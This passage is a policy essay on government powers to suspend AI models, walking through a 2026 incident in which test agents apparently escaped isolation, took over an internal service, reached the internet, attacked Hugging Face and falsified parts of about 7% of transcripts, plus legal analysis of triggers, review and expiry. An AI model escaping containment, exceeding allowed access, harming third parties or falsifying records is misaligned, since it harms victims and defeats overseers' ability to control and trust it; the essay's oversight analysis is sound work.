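For this reason, governments shouldn't rely on shutdown powers alone, but the powers could still be useful. A new ability often appears first in a model that, like Fable 5, runs only on servers its developer can control. Shutting down such a model could delay the ability's spread by a few months, which could give software makers time to fix the flaws it exposes.

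Backers of the Kill Switch Act also dispute that it would hold the industry back. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of them calls the bill a "braking system" and predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. That may be true, since a careful bank would want its developer to have that ability anyway. It is much less obvious that customers will welcome the government's power to order a shutdown, because the same bank could lose its AI system without knowing when it would get it back.

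## Starting, reviewing and ending an AI emergency

A bank that loses its AI system to a government order will want to know what allowed officials to issue the order, who can overturn it, and when it will end. The answers depend largely on which trigger the law uses.

### Three kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it | How it causes false alarms | How it causes late action |
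|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Records of the damage, and proof that a particular AI system caused it | The victim has the damage; the developer has the records that identify the model | Officials blame the wrong model or company | Someone has to be hurt first |
| A measured capability or test result | A score on a test of, for example, hacking ability | The developer, and any government testers with access | The model is capable but well contained | The test misses an ability, or nobody runs it in time |
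| An official's judgment of imminent danger | Warnings, intelligence and early test results | Companies and agencies, often in secret | Officials overreact to a thin report, or want to punish a critic | Officials wait for certainty |

Harm is the hardest trigger to abuse, because outsiders can usually see whether it happened. But they can't always tell what caused it. When Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, it didn't know which model had powered them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An official who could act only after harm would not have known whom to send an order to. A high threshold, like the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million in damage, delays action further.

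A test can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but dangerous models may be rare enough that most warnings are false. Suppose officials test 200 models a year, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. On average, it will produce about 2 correct warnings and 10 false ones a year. A warning is therefore a good reason to inspect a model or demand better security, but a weak reason to shut the model down.

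An official's judgment can cover dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, but people can also overreact or underreact. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department overreacted to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's staff underreacted to an early sign of the Hugging Face breach.

It would make sense to attach a different power to each trigger. A test result could allow an inspection, and an official's judgment could allow a restriction lasting a few days. A longer restriction would need evidence of actual harm or of a specific way serious harm could soon happen.

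Some incidents may also move too fast for any official to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, modeled on stock market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7%, a rule that applies for most of the trading day. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of increasingly severe measures that officials authorize. A developer could build a circuit breaker that stops every test run when one agent reaches the internet without permission, but it would work only if the developer's monitoring detected the access.

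### The Hugging Face breach under an invented law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the AI agents in these tests from the internet and from one another. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

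Suppose a standby law had already been in force, with these rules:

- A developer must tell a federal duty officer within 24 hours if its agents break out of a test environment or take over a system.
- A company attacked by AI agents must report the attack within 24 hours of detecting it.
- The duty officer can stop a model for up to 72 hours if there is good reason to believe that serious harm is imminent.
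- After a breakout, the developer can't restart the tests until it has explained the cause to the duty officer and shown that it has fixed it.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The last column is an estimate of what the invented law could have changed.

| Date | What happened | What the law could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents misusing OpenAI's research network; staff advise that the test need not stop | A stop two weeks before the attack, if the duty officer disagreed with the staff |
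| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, repairs it, and resumes the tests | A longer pause |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet | Nothing, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Very little, because nobody had traced them to OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An earlier report to officials |
| July 19 | An alert arrives; OpenAI starts stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Probably nothing |
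| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack | The same discovery several days earlier |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI reports the model family shut down, then stops all remaining training and use of the research model | A complete stop three to five days earlier |

The best opportunity was on July 5, when OpenAI had strong evidence that its agents had taken over a system and the attack was still six days away. OpenAI closed the security hole and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet the next day. The restart rule would have required OpenAI to explain why its agents had behaved this way. That would probably have delayed the tests, but it might not have prevented the attack. Incident response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, and the agents later escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

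An official would have found it harder to overrule OpenAI on June 27, when no outsider had been harmed and the company's own staff saw no need to stop. An even earlier sign came in late May, when an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

From July 8 to July 13, stopping the attack depended on detecting it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Many of the agents' runs had also stopped early on July 12, and METR could not find out why.

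After the attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20, the companies discovered that they had both found the same stolen credentials and that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had seen that name by July 14 and reported it, officials could have called OpenAI that day. The call would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have stopped other agents from gaining wide access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

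The power to order a stop would by itself have saved only the three to five days after July 20. The reporting duties and the restart rule could have saved more time. In the time budget for safeguards, most of the delay was in detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

### Who declares an emergency and who must agree

A single official can act quickly but can also act on a bad idea without anyone else's agreement. Suppose two officials each approve 20% of false alarms and reject 10% of real emergencies. If both must agree and they judge independently, they will approve 4% of false alarms and reject 19% of real emergencies. In practice they would read the same briefing and make many of the same mistakes, so requiring a second approval would stop fewer false alarms and reject fewer real emergencies than in this example.

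One compromise is to let a technical duty officer impose a 72-hour stop alone, but require two agencies to agree to a longer one. One of those agencies should have staff who can test the model. Commerce acted without interagency review in June, so officials elsewhere in government had no formal chance to ask whether the evidence supported a worldwide suspension.

The president could make the declaration instead. That would increase political accountability, but it would also politicize technical questions and could be slow at night or during another crisis.

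Officials should publish their reasons in stages. Within a day, they could name the model, the restriction, the general type of danger and what the company must do to get the restriction lifted. Within two weeks, they could publish the detailed evidence, leaving out anything that would help an attacker exploit an unfixed flaw.

Early reasons will sometimes be wrong. Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and, on July 30, its account of which outside parties were involved, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Officials should therefore label their first statement provisional and correct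 it publicly.

Outside investigators also need a legal right to see the evidence. METR got unusually good access, including over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admits that some of its editing decisions were affected by concern that the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have this concern, because they would not depend on invitations.

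Even complete records may mislead officials. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A good law would make developers keep copies of important records where the agents can't alter them.

### How courts have recently read emergency powers

Courts have little say over EUAs and PREP Act declarations, but they can decide whether a statute gives officials the power they claim. In the most important recent example, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits.

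The act lets a president "regulate" imports, but it never mentions tariffs or taxes. Chief Justice John Roberts found it unlikely that Congress had granted such a large power through such an ordinary word. The justices did not decide whether the emergencies were real.

Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates decisions of vast economic or political importance. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. That part of the opinion lacked a majority because the other three justices who ruled against the tariffs thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

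The decision would make it riskier to base an AI shutdown power on general words in an old statute. It doesn't rule out every use of IEEPA, because the act expressly lets a president "prohibit" certain dealings that involve foreign interests. An order blocking foreign customers' access to a model would fit that wording better than a tariff did, but an order cutting off Americans would be much harder to defend. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and judges used limits of this kind to block restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020.

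LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed US laws that officials might use, including IEEPA, export controls and the Defense Production Act. It concluded that they could not support a complete system for licensing advanced AI, although some could support parts of one. Officials who lose in court under one law may therefore try another. Justice Brett Kavanaugh similarly noted in his dissent in the tariff case that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs. A new AI law should explicitly name the power to suspend a model and say whether officials can still use older laws for the same purpose.

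The tariff case also shows the danger of slow review. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. According to *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026), importers had paid an estimated $200 billion or more by the time the justices ruled, and the decision did not settle how they would get it back. An AI developer might never recover customers who left during a year-long shutdown. The justices also ordered one of the two cases dismissed because the companies had sued in the wrong court. An AI law should specify which court hears challenges and set a deadline for its ruling.

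Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how differently judges can treat urgent claims about national security. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to block a parallel label but agreed that the case needed a quick final decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). The California judge ruled for Anthropic again in August. Axios reported then that the government was expected to appeal and that the D.C. Circuit case was still pending.

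A judge reviewing an AI shutdown could ask whether the evidence reasonably supports the order, whether the statute covers the danger, and whether officials considered a milder measure. The judge shouldn't have to rerun the technical tests. If some of the evidence is secret, lawyers with security clearances could challenge it on the company's behalf.

### Speech, due process and property

A company could also argue that a shutdown order violates the Constitution, even if Congress had clearly authorized it.

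**Speech.** Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favor restricting dangerous AI, write that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with one, but not the model's weights. The best-known case on software as speech, about encryption code in the 1990s, is not binding precedent.

The developer would probably call the order a "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher write that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify one. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system with proper safeguards. An order to suspend a hosted model because it helps people attack water systems should therefore be easier to defend than one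 forbidding engineers to publish a paper about the flaw.

Officials also can't use a shutdown to punish a company for its opinions. In the August ruling on the supply-chain label, the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. The judge in Anthropic's case found that it should have had that chance before the government applied the label. But in a real emergency, the government can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

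In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger. The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days, and the closure order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing. An AI law with similar deadlines would have a good chance of surviving a due process claim.

**Taking of property.** The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer whose model earned $5 million a day would lose $150 million in a 30-day shutdown, but it probably could not recover that money under this rule. During World War II, the government ordered many gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. In 1958, the Supreme Court ruled that the owners were not entitled to compensation, partly because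 the government had never taken possession of the mines.

The developer would have a better case if officials seized the model's weights for their own use or published its trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has recognized as property. Congress could also compensate developers for mistaken shutdowns. That would be fairer to a company that had done nothing wrong, but officials might hesitate to act if each order could cost their agency $150 million.

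### Ways to end an emergency

The simplest safeguard is a fixed expiry date, after which the order lapses unless officials extend it. How well this works depends on the rule for extensions. Successive health secretaries kept renewing the 90-day COVID-19 public health emergency for more than three years. Many of those renewals may have been justified, but an official who declared an emergency may be reluctant to admit that it is over.

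Congress could make the decision instead. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, however, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress usually needs a veto-proof majority to end one early. Presidents were still renewing an emergency over Iran more than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. An AI law could make an emergency end automatically unless Congress votes to continue it.

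This would give Congress real control, but Congress sometimes misses deadlines for reasons unrelated to the danger. It let the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information lapse twice. Expiry dates can also help Congress discard powers it no longer wants. The Defense Production Act began with seven parts, and LawAI notes that Congress has let four lapse.

A reasonable compromise would keep the statute permanent but put strict limits on each emergency. Officials could act for 30 days, then extend the emergency once, for 60 days, if outside experts had published an opinion on the danger. After 90 days, only Congress could extend it. The law could guarantee a vote before the deadline so that a few members could not block one by delaying.

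The powers used in an emergency should also have separate end dates.

| Power | When it should end | What should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | As soon as the company meets the published criteria, or on the expiry date | The duty to keep records |
| Permission | After a notice period long enough for users to switch | Monitoring of safeguards still in use |
| Immunity | For new actions, when the related permission or prohibition ends | Protection for earlier actions |

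Suppose officials order a developer to withdraw its AI model on March 1, and the developer fixes the flaw by March 12. Officials should lift the ban that day, because keeping it longer would hurt customers without making anyone safer. But a hospital using a hurriedly changed AI tool under an emergency permission might need until June to get ordinary approval. If that permission also ended on March 12, the hospital would have to stop using a tool its patients depended on.

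The year's notice for COVID-19 drugs was meant to avoid that kind of disruption, but software usually needs less time because nobody has to use up or return old stock. Immunity should not outlast the need for it by years. The PREP Act's COVID-19 protection may do so, since it lasts until the end of 2029. Tolliver should stay protected for what it did on March 2, but not for a careless filter it installs in August.

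Ending a prohibition too early is also dangerous. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove the threat before they relax containment, or the same conditions will return. For example, when OpenAI restarted on July 7, it had repaired one flaw but had not dealt with the behavior that led agents to exploit it. The criteria for lifting an order should therefore cover both the cause of the incident and the flaw that exposed it.

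### Exercises and prepared files

When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial AI models to study the attackers' records, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. It analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it estimates would normally have taken days. It now advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

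No emergency statute would have solved that problem on the day. Developers could solve it beforehand by verifying security teams and giving them access that the usual filters don't block. An exercise would probably have shown that the teams needed this access.

Officials need prepared files too. For each advanced model, a file could contain:

- the names and night phone numbers of people who can stop it
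- a list of the places where it runs, including internal tests
- the latest test results and known weaknesses
- critical customers, and the earlier version they could use
- a draft order for each type of restriction

The list of places where the model runs matters because even a well-drafted shutdown order could miss a version. On July 29, six days after OpenAI's teams had reported that the research model's family was shut down, the company found another version still running and shut it down too.

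The file should also include agreements with outside investigators. METR and its partner Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, began work at OpenAI on July 29, more than a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The initial plan allowed two days on site, but the investigators needed more complete data, so OpenAI later invited them back twice. If both sides had already agreed on access, the investigators could have started sooner and asked for the right records the first time.

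OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behavior require a response, and on who can pause a system, isolate it or approve its return. The people who apply these rules will need practice. One exercise could give a duty officer the June 27 alert without revealing what happened next, and see whether the officer stops the test. Another could use a harmless alert that looks almost the same, because officers who only drilled on emergencies would learn to order a shutdown every time.
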